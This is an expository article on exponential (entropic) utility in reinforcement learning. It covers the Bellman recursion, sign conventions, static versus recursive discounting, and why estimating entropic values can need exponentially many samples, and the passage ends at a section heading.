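# Exponential (entropic) utility in reinforcement learning: why it is hard to learn and how many samples it takes

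## What does an agent with exponential utility try to maximise?

Exponential utility is a rule for ranking uncertain outcomes. A standard reinforcement learning agent ranks its options by their average total reward. An agent with exponential utility averages the exponential of the total reward instead. The risk parameter β determines whether the best or the worst outcomes weigh more heavily in the agent's choices. The rule came from operations research in the 1970s and spread to control engineering, finance and machine learning. It preserves much of the mathematics that makes sequential decisions tractable, but the amount of data an agent needs to learn under it can grow exponentially with the size of β times the length of the task.

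### The learning problem

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn to act well from experience. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which is always in one of S states. At each step, the agent picks one of A actions and receives a reward, and the process moves to a random next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) studies a version in which an episode lasts a fixed number of steps H, the horizon, and every reward is between 0 and 1. The return R is the sum of these rewards, so it lies between 0 and H. A policy specifies an action for each state at each step. Because the transitions are random, a policy determines only the probability distribution of the return, so the agent needs a way to rank these distributions.

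The horizon H can overstate the largest return an agent could get. A hundred-step game that gives a reward of 1 on its last step and 0 before that has H = 100, but its return is never more than 1. Essakine and Vernade therefore use the maximal achievable return, G_max, which is at most H and is the largest total reward possible in one episode under any policy and any random outcome.

Tasks with no last step usually use a discount factor γ below 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, and the return is the sum of these discounted rewards. If each reward is at most 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), so this quantity, called the effective horizon, replaces H. If γ is 0.99, the effective horizon is 100.

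An agent that knew all the transition probabilities could compute an optimal policy without any experience. A learning agent has to estimate them, and how hard that is depends on how it gets its data. Under the forward model, it can only play whole episodes from the start state, so it has to reach a remote state to learn what happens there. Under the generative model, it has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action it chooses, so it can estimate the probabilities at a state without having to reach it first.

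Researchers measure success in two main ways. In best policy identification the agent explores until a stopping rule fires and then outputs one policy. Write V* for the best achievable value from the start state and V^π for the value of the policy π that it outputs. The procedure is (ε, δ)-PAC, short for "probably approximately correct", if

P(V* − V^π ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, the output must be within 0.1 reward units of the optimum in at least 95% of runs. The sample complexity is the number of episodes or simulator calls this takes. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses the other measure, regret, which is the sum over all episodes of the gap between V* and the value of the policy the agent used in that episode. Unlike a PAC guarantee, regret counts the loss from every bad episode during exploration.

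Both measures refer to the value of a policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning that value is the expected return, E[R].

### From utility to the entropic value

The expected return ignores risk. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) compares a lottery ticket that pays 1000 with probability 0.05, and otherwise nothing, with a sure 50. Both have an expected value of 50, but most people take the sure money. Economists describe such preferences with a utility function u, where u(x) is the worth of an amount x to the decision maker, who maximises expected utility. Expected utility has no natural unit, so it helps to convert it back into an amount, called the certainty equivalent. For a random return R, this is the sure amount V whose utility equals the expected utility of R, that is, u(V) = E[u(R)].

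Exponential utility is the choice

u(x) = (exp(βx) − 1)/β, for β ≠ 0.

Dividing by β keeps the function increasing whichever sign β has. For positive β the curve bends upwards, so that each further unit of reward is worth more than the last. For negative β it bends downwards and flattens out. Putting this function into the definition of the certainty equivalent gives

(exp(βV) − 1)/β = (E[exp(βR)] − 1)/β.

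The constants cancel, leaving exp(βV) = E[exp(βR)], and taking logarithms gives the objective:

V = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)].

The agent maximises the entropic value of its return R, (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], which much of the literature calls the entropic risk measure. The quantity inside the logarithm, Z = E[exp(βR)], is the exponential value. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the logarithm and the factor 1/β change the units but not the ranking of policies. Maximising the entropic value is equivalent to maximising Z when β is positive and minimising Z when β is negative.

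The change of units still matters when counting samples. Fei and colleagues observe that V, like the expected return, lies between 0 and H for every β. An error of ε = 0.1 therefore means a tenth of a reward unit for every agent, so the exponential number of samples required cannot be an artefact of measuring values on an exponential scale.

Adding a constant c to every possible return multiplies Z by exp(βc), and the logarithm turns that factor into a shift:

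V(R + c) = V(R) + c.

An agent with exponential utility judges the gambles ahead of it the same way whether it has already earned 3 units or 300. Economists measure this with the Arrow–Pratt coefficient of risk aversion, −u″(x)/u′(x), which for exponential utility equals −β at every x. According to *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), no other risk-sensitive utility function has a constant coefficient. This constancy is a doubtful description of people, since the rich and the poor rarely feel the same about the same bet. But it makes sequential decisions much simpler, because the agent doesn't need to remember what it has earned so far. This is why exponential utility still has an exact Bellman equation, the step-by-step recursion behind most planning methods.

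For small β the objective has a familiar form. The logarithm of E[exp(βR)] is the cumulant generating function of the return, and its power series begins βE[R] + (β²/2)Var(R). Division by β gives

V = E[R] + (β/2)Var(R) + terms of order β² and higher.

When β is near zero, the agent maximises the mean plus a bonus for variance if β is positive, or minus a penalty for variance if β is negative. The next term is β²/6 times the third central moment, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, and later terms involve higher moments. If the return is normally distributed, all the terms after the variance are zero and the mean-variance formula is exact.

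At β = 0 the formula for V is undefined, because it divides by zero, but its limit is the expected return. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, therefore define the objective at zero separately, as E[R]. This limit depends on the logarithm and the factor 1/β. Zhang and colleagues leave both out and use the exponential multiplied by the sign of the parameter, so as the parameter approaches zero, their utility tends to the same constant, 1 or −1, for every policy. As β goes to plus infinity, V tends to the largest return that has any chance of occurring, and as β goes to minus infinity, it tends to the smallest. In between, V is at least the mean when β is positive and at most the mean when β is negative.

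### A gamble with two outcomes

Suppose an episode has ten steps, and the first action decides everything. The risky action leads with equal chance to a total return of 10 or of 0. The safe action leads to a return of 4 for certain. The safe action is worth 4 at every β, since there is nothing random about it. The risky one is worth

V = (1/β) log((1 + exp(10β))/2).

Its mean is 5 and its variance 25, so the mean-variance approximation is 5 + 12.5β.

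| β | Value of the gamble | Mean-variance approximation | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.69 | −7.5 | the sure 4 |
| −0.1 | 3.80 | 3.75 | the sure 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | the gamble |
| 0.1 | 6.20 | 6.25 | the gamble |
| 1 | 9.31 | 17.5 | the gamble |

The agent switches between the two actions at β ≈ −0.082, where the gamble is worth exactly 4. The approximation is off by only 0.05 at β = ±0.1. At β = ±1 it is useless, because it values the gamble below its worst outcome or above its best one, while the true value always lies between 0 and 10.

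In the row for β = 1, the win dominates the exponential average, contributing exp(10) ≈ 22,026 while the loss contributes 1. The agent therefore values the gamble almost as much as a certain win, less log 2 ≈ 0.69 because the win has only an even chance. At β = −1 the loss dominates instead, contributing 1 while the win contributes about 0.00005, so the value is about 0.69 above the certain loss's value of 0.

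That deduction grows only with the logarithm of the odds. If the chance of winning falls from one half to one in a thousand, the expected return drops to 0.01, but the agent with β = 1 still values the gamble at 3.14. Someone who tried it a hundred times would have about a 90% chance of never winning, and would then conclude that the gamble was worth nothing. Exponential averages take so many samples to estimate because rare outcomes can have a large effect on them.

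### The sign of β and the scale of the rewards

The sign convention for β varies between papers. In the formula above, positive β is risk-seeking and negative β is risk-averse. Fei and colleagues, Essakine and Vernade, Marthe and colleagues, and Jonnalagadda and colleagues use this convention. Others put a minus sign in front of β in both places, so that the value is −(1/β) log E[exp(−βR)] and positive β is risk-averse. Mortensen and Talebi (2026) do this in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, following the actuarial literature, and note the lack of consensus. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) use the same convention. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz also use it, but they write the risk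 parameter as γ, which elsewhere usually means the discount factor.

From here on, β > 0 means risk-seeking and β < 0 means risk-averse. Results from papers with the opposite convention appear with the sign of β reversed. Many sample bounds contain only the absolute value |β|, so a mismatch in sign convention is easy to miss.

The meaning of the parameter's sign also depends on whether the problem uses costs or rewards. Control theorists often minimise a cost C, as in *Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control* (Biswas and Borkar, 2023), and for them a positive parameter is risk-averse because it gives large costs more weight. In ordinary problems, one can turn costs into rewards by changing their sign, but Biswas and Borkar warn that this fails here. Minimising the entropic value of C with parameter β is the same as maximising the entropic value of −C with parameter −β, so changing the sign of the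 costs but not of β turns a risk-averse agent into a risk-seeking one.

Nor does the size of β mean anything until one knows the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by w gives

(1/β) log E[exp(βwR)] = w × (1/(wβ)) log E[exp(wβR)].

The right-hand side is w times the value that an agent with parameter wβ assigns to the original return. Multiplying rewards by w therefore has the same effect on choices as multiplying β by w. An agent with β = −0.05 values the gamble on 10 or 0 at 4.38 and prefers it to the sure 4. When all the amounts are ten times larger, the same agent values the gamble on 100 or 0 at only 13.7 and takes the sure 40. If the numbers grew only because the currency unit became ten times smaller, the choice should not change, and β must be divided by ten to preserve it.

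The entropic value does not scale in proportion to the rewards, so it is not positively homogeneous. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) gives this as one reason to prefer a related measure, the entropic value at risk, which does. Marthe and colleagues consider the problem milder in Markov decision processes than in finance, because researchers usually normalise rewards to a fixed range. For rewards in [0,1], a risk parameter of 1 has a definite meaning, but that meaning differs between a task of 5 steps and one of 500. A product such as |β|G_max, or the cruder |β|H, stays the same under every change of units. In the gamble, |β|G_max is 1 for the agent with β = −0.1, which is mildly cautious, and 10 for the agent with β = −1, which considers little besides the worst case. The exponent of the sample bounds contains this product, not β alone.

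### Where the criterion came from, and why people use it

Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced exponential utility to sequential decisions in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). They maximised the "certain equivalent reward" of a Markov decision process under constant risk sensitivity, and gave methods for computing good policies when the process is known. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz credit them with the field's name, and many authors still use "risk-sensitive" to mean only exponential utility.

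Control theorists took up the idea, and Biswas and Borkar recount that a series of works by Peter Whittle in the 1980s did much to advance it. Much of the appeal was that exponential utility avoids problems with the alternatives. Maximising the average return ignores fluctuations. A weighted sum of mean and variance, as in Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory, accounts for them but does not fit dynamic programming, because a plan that is optimal today may stop being optimal tomorrow. Exponential utility avoids this problem and takes account of all the moments of the return. It also suits finance, where wealth compounds, so maximising a power of final wealth over a long period leads to the same kind of exponential average.

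Control engineers also valued a connection with robustness, meaning good performance when the model of the system is wrong. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe the general form of this connection. For negative β, the entropic value equals the lowest total that an imaginary opponent can reach by replacing the true probabilities P with others, Q:

V = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + (1/|β|) KL(Q‖P) }.

Here E_Q is the average under the altered probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far they are from the true ones. The KL term penalises the opponent for changing the probabilities. In the gamble with β = −0.1, the opponent does best by lowering the chance of winning from 50% to about 27%. That brings the mean down to 2.69, the penalty adds 1.11, and the sum is the 3.80 in the table. A more negative β shrinks the penalty and makes the agent more cautious. Someone who worries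 that their model of the world is wrong, and not just about bad luck, therefore has a reason to use the criterion.

Another reason is that a risk-averse value limits the chance of disaster. For negative β and any threshold T, Chernoff's inequality gives

P(R ≤ T) ≤ exp(−|β|(V − T)).

A policy whose entropic value lies well above T therefore has a provably small chance of a return at or below T. Marthe and colleagues use this inequality to find policies for objectives that are easier to understand, such as the probability of falling short of a target, or the value at risk (a low quantile of the return). Those objectives are hard to optimise directly in a Markov decision process. Exponential utility is much easier to optimise. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) had already shown in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that, among expected utilities, only the linear and exponential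 ones can be optimised exactly by dynamic programming. However, the parameter β is hard to interpret. A manager can say that losses above a million are acceptable one year in twenty, but hardly anyone can say offhand whether β = −0.3 matches their preferences.

Most of these arguments favour caution, and the applications that Jonnalagadda and colleagues list, including healthcare, robotics and autonomous driving, require negative β. Risk-seeking can also be useful. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) trains language models with positive β, which shifts the objective from the mean reward of a model's answers towards the reward of its best ones. This is meant to keep the model exploring instead of settling on the kind of answer to which it already assigns the highest probability.

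## Does dynamic programming still work with exponential utility?

Dynamic programming finds the best action in every state at the last step, uses the resulting values to find the best actions one step earlier, and continues back to the start. With a fixed horizon and no discounting, this works for exponential utility and takes about as much computation as it does for the expected return. The usual form of the method fails with discounting, and the two ways of fixing it lead to different behaviour.

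### The Bellman equation and its exponential form

Suppose the agent is in state s at step h, takes action a and receives the reward r. Write R′ for the total reward from step h+1 onwards. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

E[exp(β(r + R′))] = exp(βr) × E[exp(βR′)].

Given the next state s′, the average of exp(βR′) is exp(βV_{h+1}(s′)), by the definition of the entropic value. Averaging over s′, taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

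Q_h(s,a) = r + (1/β) log E[exp(βV_{h+1}(s′))].

Here Q_h(s,a) is the entropic value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. The recursion starts from V_{H+1} = 0 and sets V_h(s) to the largest Q_h(s,a) over the actions. Taking the maximum at each step works because Q_h never falls when V_{h+1} rises at some next state, whatever the sign of β. One policy is therefore optimal for every subproblem. Marthe and colleagues point out in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* that most other risk measures lack this property. The agent also gains nothing by randomising. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026), which is mainly about teams of agents with partial information, gives the same recursion for random policies. The exponential value of a random choice is an average over its actions, so some single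 action does at least as well.

Applying the exponential function to both sides removes the logarithm. With Z_h = exp(βV_h), the equation for a fixed policy becomes

Z_h(s) = exp(βr) × E[Z_{h+1}(s′)], with Z_{H+1} = 1.

The optimal action maximises the right-hand side if β is positive and minimises it if β is negative. Rewards enter the equation through multiplication instead of addition, but the right-hand side is still linear in the transition probabilities, as in the risk-neutral equation. Essakine and Vernade base their learning algorithm on this form.

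A two-day example illustrates the recursion. On day one, a worker can stay put or travel. Staying earns 1 and leaves the worker at a poor site on day two. Travelling earns nothing and leads with equal probability to a rich site or a poor one. On day two, the rich site pays 5, while the poor site offers a choice between a sure 1 and a coin toss that pays 4 or nothing. We set β = −1, so a smaller Z is better.

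Backward induction starts with day two. The rich site has Z = exp(−5) ≈ 0.007. At the poor site, the sure 1 has Z = exp(−1) ≈ 0.368, and the coin toss has Z = (1 + exp(−4))/2 ≈ 0.509, so the worker takes the sure 1. On day one, staying has Z = exp(−1) × 0.368 ≈ 0.135 and travelling has Z = (0.007 + 0.368)/2 ≈ 0.187, so the worker stays.

| Choice | Z at β = −1 | V at β = −1 | Best expected return |
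|---|---|---|---|
| Poor site: sure 1 | 0.368 | 1 | 1 |
| Poor site: coin toss | 0.509 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Day one: stay | 0.135 | 2 | 3 |
| Day one: travel | 0.187 | 1.67 | 3.5 |

A risk-neutral worker would make the opposite choice both times, travelling on day one and tossing the coin at a poor site. That plan is worth only 1.35 to the worker with β = −1.

In general, an agent that knows the transition probabilities averages Z_{h+1} over at most S next states for each step, state and action. Planning therefore takes about H × S² × A multiplications, as it does for the expected return. The only extra work is an exponential for each reward and a logarithm to convert each Z back to V. Exponential utility becomes hard when the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, because estimating the average of Z_{h+1} can take exponentially many samples.

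Planning does have one smaller, numerical problem. Double precision, the usual format for numbers on a computer, goes up to about 1.8 × 10^308, which is exp(709.8). If β = 1 and the return can reach 710, a program that computes Z directly gets infinity. With negative β, the error is harder to notice. A number as small as exp(−746) rounds to zero, so actions with very different values can all have Z = 0, and the program can't rank them.

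The remedy is the log-sum-exp trick. The program stores V instead of Z, finds the largest exponent m = max βV(s′) among the possible next states, and uses the identity

log E[exp(βV(s′))] = m + log E[exp(βV(s′) − m)].

Every exponent on the right-hand side is at most zero, so nothing can overflow, and any term that rounds to zero would have made almost no difference. For β = 1 and two equally likely next states worth 1000 and 990, computing exp(1000) directly would overflow, but the right-hand side gives 1000 + log((1 + exp(−10))/2) ≈ 999.31.

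### Why almost no other objective works

Marthe and colleagues, in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, asked which objectives dynamic programming can optimise exactly without discounting. They let the method store the entire probability distribution of the return for each state and action. In each state, it picks the action whose distribution scores highest on the objective and passes that distribution back to the previous step. They call an objective "Bellman optimizable" if this procedure finds an optimal policy in every Markov decision process. Their theorem covers all objectives that change continuously with the return distribution, including those that are not expected utilities. Of these, only the expected return, the exponential utilities, and rescaled versions that rank policies in the same way are Bellman optimizable.

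The proof starts from two properties that any such objective must have. The first is independence. Suppose an agent prefers return distribution A to distribution B, and a random transition leads either to a choice between them or to a third distribution, C. Dynamic programming chooses between A and B without using C, so mixing both with C must not reverse the preference. Quantiles such as the median violate this property. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences are continuous and satisfy independence must maximise E[f(R)] for some utility function f.

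The other property is that adding the same amount to A and B leaves the preference between them unchanged. Dynamic programming needs this because it works backwards, choosing between A and B without taking into account what the agent has already earned. Most utility functions lack this property. An agent with f(x) = √x takes a sure 4 over an even chance of 10 or nothing, since √4 = 2 and √10/2 ≈ 1.58. Once it has earned 100, the sure option has utility √104 ≈ 10.20 and the gamble has (√100 + √110)/2 ≈ 10.24, so the agent gambles. The best action therefore depends on past earnings, which the state doesn't record.

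To see which functions pass, let φ(m) be the sure amount that the agent values as highly as an even chance of m or nothing. If past earnings w never matter, then

f(w + φ(m)) = ½f(w) + ½f(w + m) for every w and m.

Differentiating once with respect to m and setting m = 0 gives φ′(0) = ½. Differentiating again and setting m = 0 gives

φ″(0)f′(w) + ¼f″(w) = ½f″(w), so f″(w) = 4φ″(0)f′(w).

The ratio f″/f′ is therefore the same at every level of earnings. If it is zero, f is linear. If it is a nonzero number β, then f(w) = c₁exp(βw) + c₂, which is exponential utility.

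The theorem is about optimisation, and dynamic programming can evaluate a fixed policy on more criteria than it can optimise. For example, it can compute the variance of the return by tracking the first two moments together, but it cannot in general optimise a weighted sum of mean and variance.

Enlarging the state can also get around the theorem. If the state includes the total earned so far, the agent with square-root utility has the information it needs, and dynamic programming works again. Marthe and colleagues note that this adds a continuous dimension to the problem and requires much more computation. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses this approach and sorts expected utilities into those it can optimise with or without discounting, those that also need a finite horizon, and those that need a finite horizon and no discounting. Exponential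 utility doesn't need an enlarged state as long as there is no discounting.

### Discounting changes the risk parameter over time

The most direct way to add discounting is to apply the entropic value once to the discounted return. This is the static criterion:

V = (1/β) log E[exp(β(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …))].

After the first reward, what remains is γ times a fresh discounted return G, and exp(βγG) is the exponential that an agent with risk parameter βγ would use to judge G. The value of the next state therefore has to use βγ instead of β. Writing V_β(s) for the best value with parameter β,

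V_β(s) = max over a of { r + (1/β) log E[exp(βγV_{βγ}(s′))] }.

The value at βγ depends on the value at βγ², and so on, so the risk parameter at step t is βγ^t. *RASR* (2022) derives the same schedule, and Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh used it for planning in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2023). With γ = 0.95, the parameter falls to a tenth of its starting value in about 45 steps. The agent becomes steadily less sensitive to risk because discounting shrinks the amounts at stake, even though its preferences stay the same.

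The best action in a given state can therefore change with time. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe an example that Jaquette published in 1976. At every second step, the agent chooses between two options. The bold option gives no reward now and an even chance of 8 at the next step. The cautious option gives a reward of 1 now and only a 10% chance of 8 at the next step. With γ = ½ and β = −1, the cautious option is worth 1.10 in the first round and the bold one 0.67. By the second round, discounting has made all rewards a quarter as large, and the bold option is worth 0.38 and the cautious one 0.32. The bold option remains better in every later round, so the best plan is to choose the cautious option once and the bold option from then on.

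This kind of change always stops when there are finitely many states and actions. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, prove that some optimal policy uses one fixed rule after a finite number of steps. The risk parameter βγ^t approaches zero as t grows, and a single rule is optimal for every risk parameter between some small negative number and zero. A matching result holds for positive β. That rule also maximises the expected return and, when β is negative, has the smallest second moment among the rules that do so. Jaquette stated the result in the 1970s, but Bäuerle and colleagues found that one of the inequalities in his proof was false and repaired the argument. Planning is therefore possible in principle, by computing the final rule first and then working backwards through the earlier steps.

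Time-varying plans still have a practical weakness, because an agent with the static criterion has to keep track of time and stick to its original plan. In another example from Bäuerle and colleagues, the agent can enter a lottery with a prize of 7 at every second step. It can pay 1 for an 80% chance of winning, pay nothing for a 50% chance, or receive 1 and take a 20% chance. For β = −1 and γ = 0.95, the best plan takes the 20% lottery four times and the 80% lottery ever after, and is worth 22.8. The best fixed rule always takes the 80% lottery and is worth 21.4. If the agent instead solves the problem afresh before each lottery, with β reset to −1, it takes the 20% lottery every time and never reaches the later part of its plan. Judged from the start, that behaviour is worth only 15.6.

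### Applying the risk measure at every step

The recursive criterion avoids this problem by using the same β at every step:

V(s) = max over a of { r + γ × (1/β) log E[exp(βV(s′))] }.

The static equation has the same form as the recursive one, except that βγ replaces β inside the logarithm, in the factor in front of it, and in the next state's value. Without discounting (γ = 1), the two criteria coincide. With discounting, the exponential form of the recursive equation is Z(s) = exp(βr) × (E[Z(s′)])^γ, which is no longer linear in the transition probabilities because of the power γ.

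In return, the recursive criterion restores most of standard discounted theory. Bahrami and colleagues use the fact that the operator on the right-hand side is a γ-contraction. Suppose two guesses at V differ by at most d in every state. Adding d to all future values raises the entropic value by exactly d, so the entropic values of the two guesses also differ by at most d. The update multiplies these values by γ, so the updated guesses differ by at most γd. Repeated updates therefore converge to a unique solution from any starting point. With γ = 0.99, about 690 updates reduce the error by a factor of a thousand. The optimal policy is a fixed rule that depends only on the current state, and an agent that solves the problem again later has no reason to change it.

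But this criterion measures something different. In Jaquette's example, each of three plans is the best by one standard:

| Plan | Expected return | Static value | Recursive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bold | **2.67** | 1.21 | 0.46 |
| Cautious once, then bold | 2.07 | **1.64** | 1.17 |
| Always cautious | 1.87 | 1.53 | **1.40** |

The recursive values are the lowest in every row. For negative β this holds for any policy, because the agent becomes less cautious over time under the static criterion but not under the recursive one.

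The recursive value also depends on when the agent learns the outcome of a gamble, even if the probabilities of the returns stay the same. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent receives 16 or nothing two steps from now, again with γ = ½ and β = −1. The discounted return is 4 or 0 with equal chance, and its static value is 0.67. The recursive value is 0.35 if the coin lands during the first transition, but 0.17 if it lands during the second, because discounting then shrinks the gamble's value twice instead of once. Some economists like recursive preferences because they can treat risk and time separately. Xihong Su, Julien Grand-Clément and Marek Petrik object in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* that such values depend on the order of rewards in ways that are hard to interpret or predict.

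Mortensen and Talebi, who study the recursive criterion, describe the static value as easier to interpret, but warn that a policy can control the risk of the whole trajectory and still pass through dangerous states. The recursive criterion discourages entering such states at each step, which can be desirable in one application and too cautious in another. The choice depends on what the discounted total means. If it is money that someone will eventually hold, the static value describes the risk they face, and Chernoff's inequality turns it directly into a bound on the chance of a bad result. For negative β, the recursive value also gives a valid but looser bound. If the agent has no reliable clock, or will keep replanning, the recursive criterion at least yields a policy that the agent will follow.

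Most existing sample bounds for discounted problems with a simulator are for the recursive criterion. Some neural-network methods replace the static criterion with a surrogate that is easier to optimise.

### Endless problems without discounting

Many tasks have no fixed end and no natural discount factor. One approach, which goes back to Howard and Matheson, is to look at the long-run value per step. Fix a policy and form a matrix M whose entry for states s and s′ is exp(βr(s)) × p(s′|s), the exponential of the reward times the transition probability. Multiplying by M adds one step to the exponential value, so the exponential values for n steps are the row sums of M^n. If every state can reach every other, these grow at a rate set by the largest eigenvalue ρ of M, which satisfies

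ρz(s) = exp(βr(s)) × E[z(s′)]

for some positive vector z. The entropic value per step is then (1/β) log ρ. To find the best policy, the agent maximises the right-hand side over actions if β is positive and minimises it if β is negative. An infinitely long planning problem thus becomes an eigenvalue problem with one unknown per state, plus ρ.

In the risk-neutral case, the average criterion is closely tied to discounting with γ near 1. Under the static criterion, this connection can fail. In the lottery example with β = −1, the best policy for the long-run average always takes the 20% lottery, because the stakes never shrink, but the best discounted plan eventually switches to the 80% lottery, and raising γ toward 1 only delays the switch.

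The other approach is to add up all rewards without discounting, in problems where the process is sure to end. For an agent that maximises the expected return, this is equivalent to discounting if the process continues with probability γ after each step. Su and colleagues show that the equivalence fails under exponential utility. Their example has a single state, a reward of −0.2 per step and γ = 0.9. The discounted return is always −2, so its static value is −2 for every β. If the process instead stops with probability 0.1 after each step, the average total is still −2, but some runs can last much longer than average. At β = −0.5 the entropic value is −6.06, and below about β = −0.53 it is minus infinity.

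In this example, each further step multiplies the probability by 0.9 and the exponential of the total by exp(0.2|β|). The exponential value stays finite only while the product of these two factors is below 1. With more states, the product becomes a matrix B, with entries p(s′|s) × exp(βr) for all states except the final one. The exponential value of a fixed policy is a sum over powers of B. Su and colleagues prove that, for a risk-averse agent, this value can be finite only if the spectral radius of B, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (2012) had earlier used matrix powers to compute exponential values, and had given an example in which a risk-seeking agent's value does not exist. Changing the sign of every reward causes the same failure for a risk-averse agent.

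Su and colleagues prove that a fixed rule depending only on the current state is optimal when the optimal value is finite. Earlier work required all rewards to have the same sign, but their result allows both positive and negative rewards. Value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming all still work with small changes. However, policy iteration needs a starting policy with a finite value, and Su and colleagues know of no practical way to find one. They conclude that the total-reward criterion may often suit risk-averse learning better than discounting, particularly where the discount factor was only meant to represent a chance of stopping.

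## Why does estimating an exponential average take so many samples?

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to estimate E[exp(βR)] from experience. Most of the difficulty already appears when the policy is fixed. Suppose the agent runs one policy for n independent episodes and records the returns R₁, …, R_n, each between 0 and G. We want to know how large n must be to estimate the policy's entropic value V to within ε.

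### The relative variance determines the sample size

The obvious estimator replaces the expectation in the definition of V with a sample average:

V̂ = (1/β) log[(exp(βR₁) + … + exp(βR_n))/n].

Write Ẑ for the average inside the logarithm and η for its relative error, so that Ẑ = Z(1 + η). When η is small,

V̂ − V = (1/β) log(1 + η) ≈ η/β.

The logarithm turns a relative error in Z into an absolute error in V. An average of n independent terms has 1/n times the variance of a single term, so the variance of η is 1/n times the relative variance of exp(βR), which is

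Var(exp(βR)) / E[exp(βR)]².

The typical error of V̂ is the square root of the variance of η, divided by |β|. Setting this equal to ε gives

n ≈ (relative variance) / (βε)².

With this many episodes, the error is below ε about two-thirds of the time, and raising that to 95% takes about four times as many. Estimating the ordinary mean to within ε about two-thirds of the time takes Var(R)/ε² episodes.

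Exponential utility can take fewer samples to estimate than the ordinary mean. The earlier gamble pays 10 or 0 with equal chance. At β = 1, exp(βR) is either 22,026 or 1, so its mean and standard deviation are both about 11,000. Its relative variance is therefore about 1, and estimating V to within ε = 0.1 takes about 100 episodes. Estimating the ordinary mean to the same accuracy takes 2,500, because the variance of the return is 25. If the estimated chance of winning is 0.55 instead of 0.5, the estimate of the mean is off by 0.5, but the estimate of V is off by only about 0.1. Exponential utility is hard to estimate when the outcome that dominates the exponential average is rare.

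### The worst case

Let Y = exp(βR) have mean μ and lie between m and M. The product (M − Y)(Y − m) is then never negative. Taking expectations gives E[Y²] ≤ (M + m)μ − Mm, and subtracting μ² from both sides gives

Var(Y) ≤ (M − μ)(μ − m).

This is the Bhatia–Davis inequality. The two sides are equal exactly when Y takes no values other than m and M. Essakine and Vernade divide it by μ² to bound the relative variance:

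(M − μ)(μ − m)/μ² = (M + m)/μ − Mm/μ² − 1.

The right-hand side is a quadratic in 1/μ. It peaks at μ = 2Mm/(M + m), where it equals (M − m)²/(4Mm). For returns between 0 and G, the ratio M/m is exp(|β|G) whichever sign β has, so

relative variance ≤ (exp(|β|G) − 1)² / (4 exp(|β|G)) = sinh²(|β|G/2).

Here sinh(x) is the hyperbolic sine, (exp(x) − exp(−x))/2. When |β|G is large, the bound is close to exp(|β|G)/4. When |β|G is small, the bound is close to (βG)²/4. Dividing this by (βε)² gives G²/(4ε²), the worst case for estimating an ordinary mean.

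A return reaches the bound if it equals G with probability 1/(1 + exp(βG)) and 0 otherwise. With β = 1 and G = 10, the return is 10 with a probability of about 4.5 in 100,000. This rare return of 10 adds only 0.00045 to the expected return, but it doubles Z from 1 to 2, which raises V from 0 to log 2 ≈ 0.69. The relative variance is sinh²(5) ≈ 5,506, so reaching an accuracy of ε = 0.1 takes about 550,000 episodes, compared with 2,500 in the worst case for an ordinary mean with the same range.

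Counting jackpots gives the same answer. In 550,000 episodes the agent wins about 25 times, give or take 5, a 20% error. The jackpot accounts for half of Z, so Z is off by 10% and V by 0.1.

After only 2,500 episodes, the agent has an 89% chance of having seen no jackpot, in which case V̂ is 0. If it has seen one, V̂ is 2.28. No possible result is close to 0.69. A better formula would not help, because a policy with no jackpot, whose value is 0, would also produce 2,500 zeros. Lower bounds that hold for every algorithm make this argument precise.

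The problem is hardest when the jackpot is just likely enough to affect V noticeably, and easier when it is either more or less likely than that. With a chance of one in a thousand, n falls to about 91,000, because the agent wins more often. With a chance of one in a million, V is only 0.02, so an agent that has never seen the jackpot still estimates V to within 0.1.

For a risk-averse agent, the hard case is a rare failure. Replacing every return R by G − R and changing the sign of β leaves the relative variance the same and turns V into G − V. With β = −1, the hardest policy to evaluate therefore earns 10 almost always and 0 with probability 4.5 in 100,000. This rare failure lowers V from 10 to 9.31, and estimating V to within 0.1 again takes about 550,000 episodes. After 2,500 episodes, an agent has usually seen no failures, so the policy looks perfectly safe. A rare jackpot is easy to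 handle at β = −1 because it hardly changes the average of exp(−R).

### Small samples understate the effect of risk

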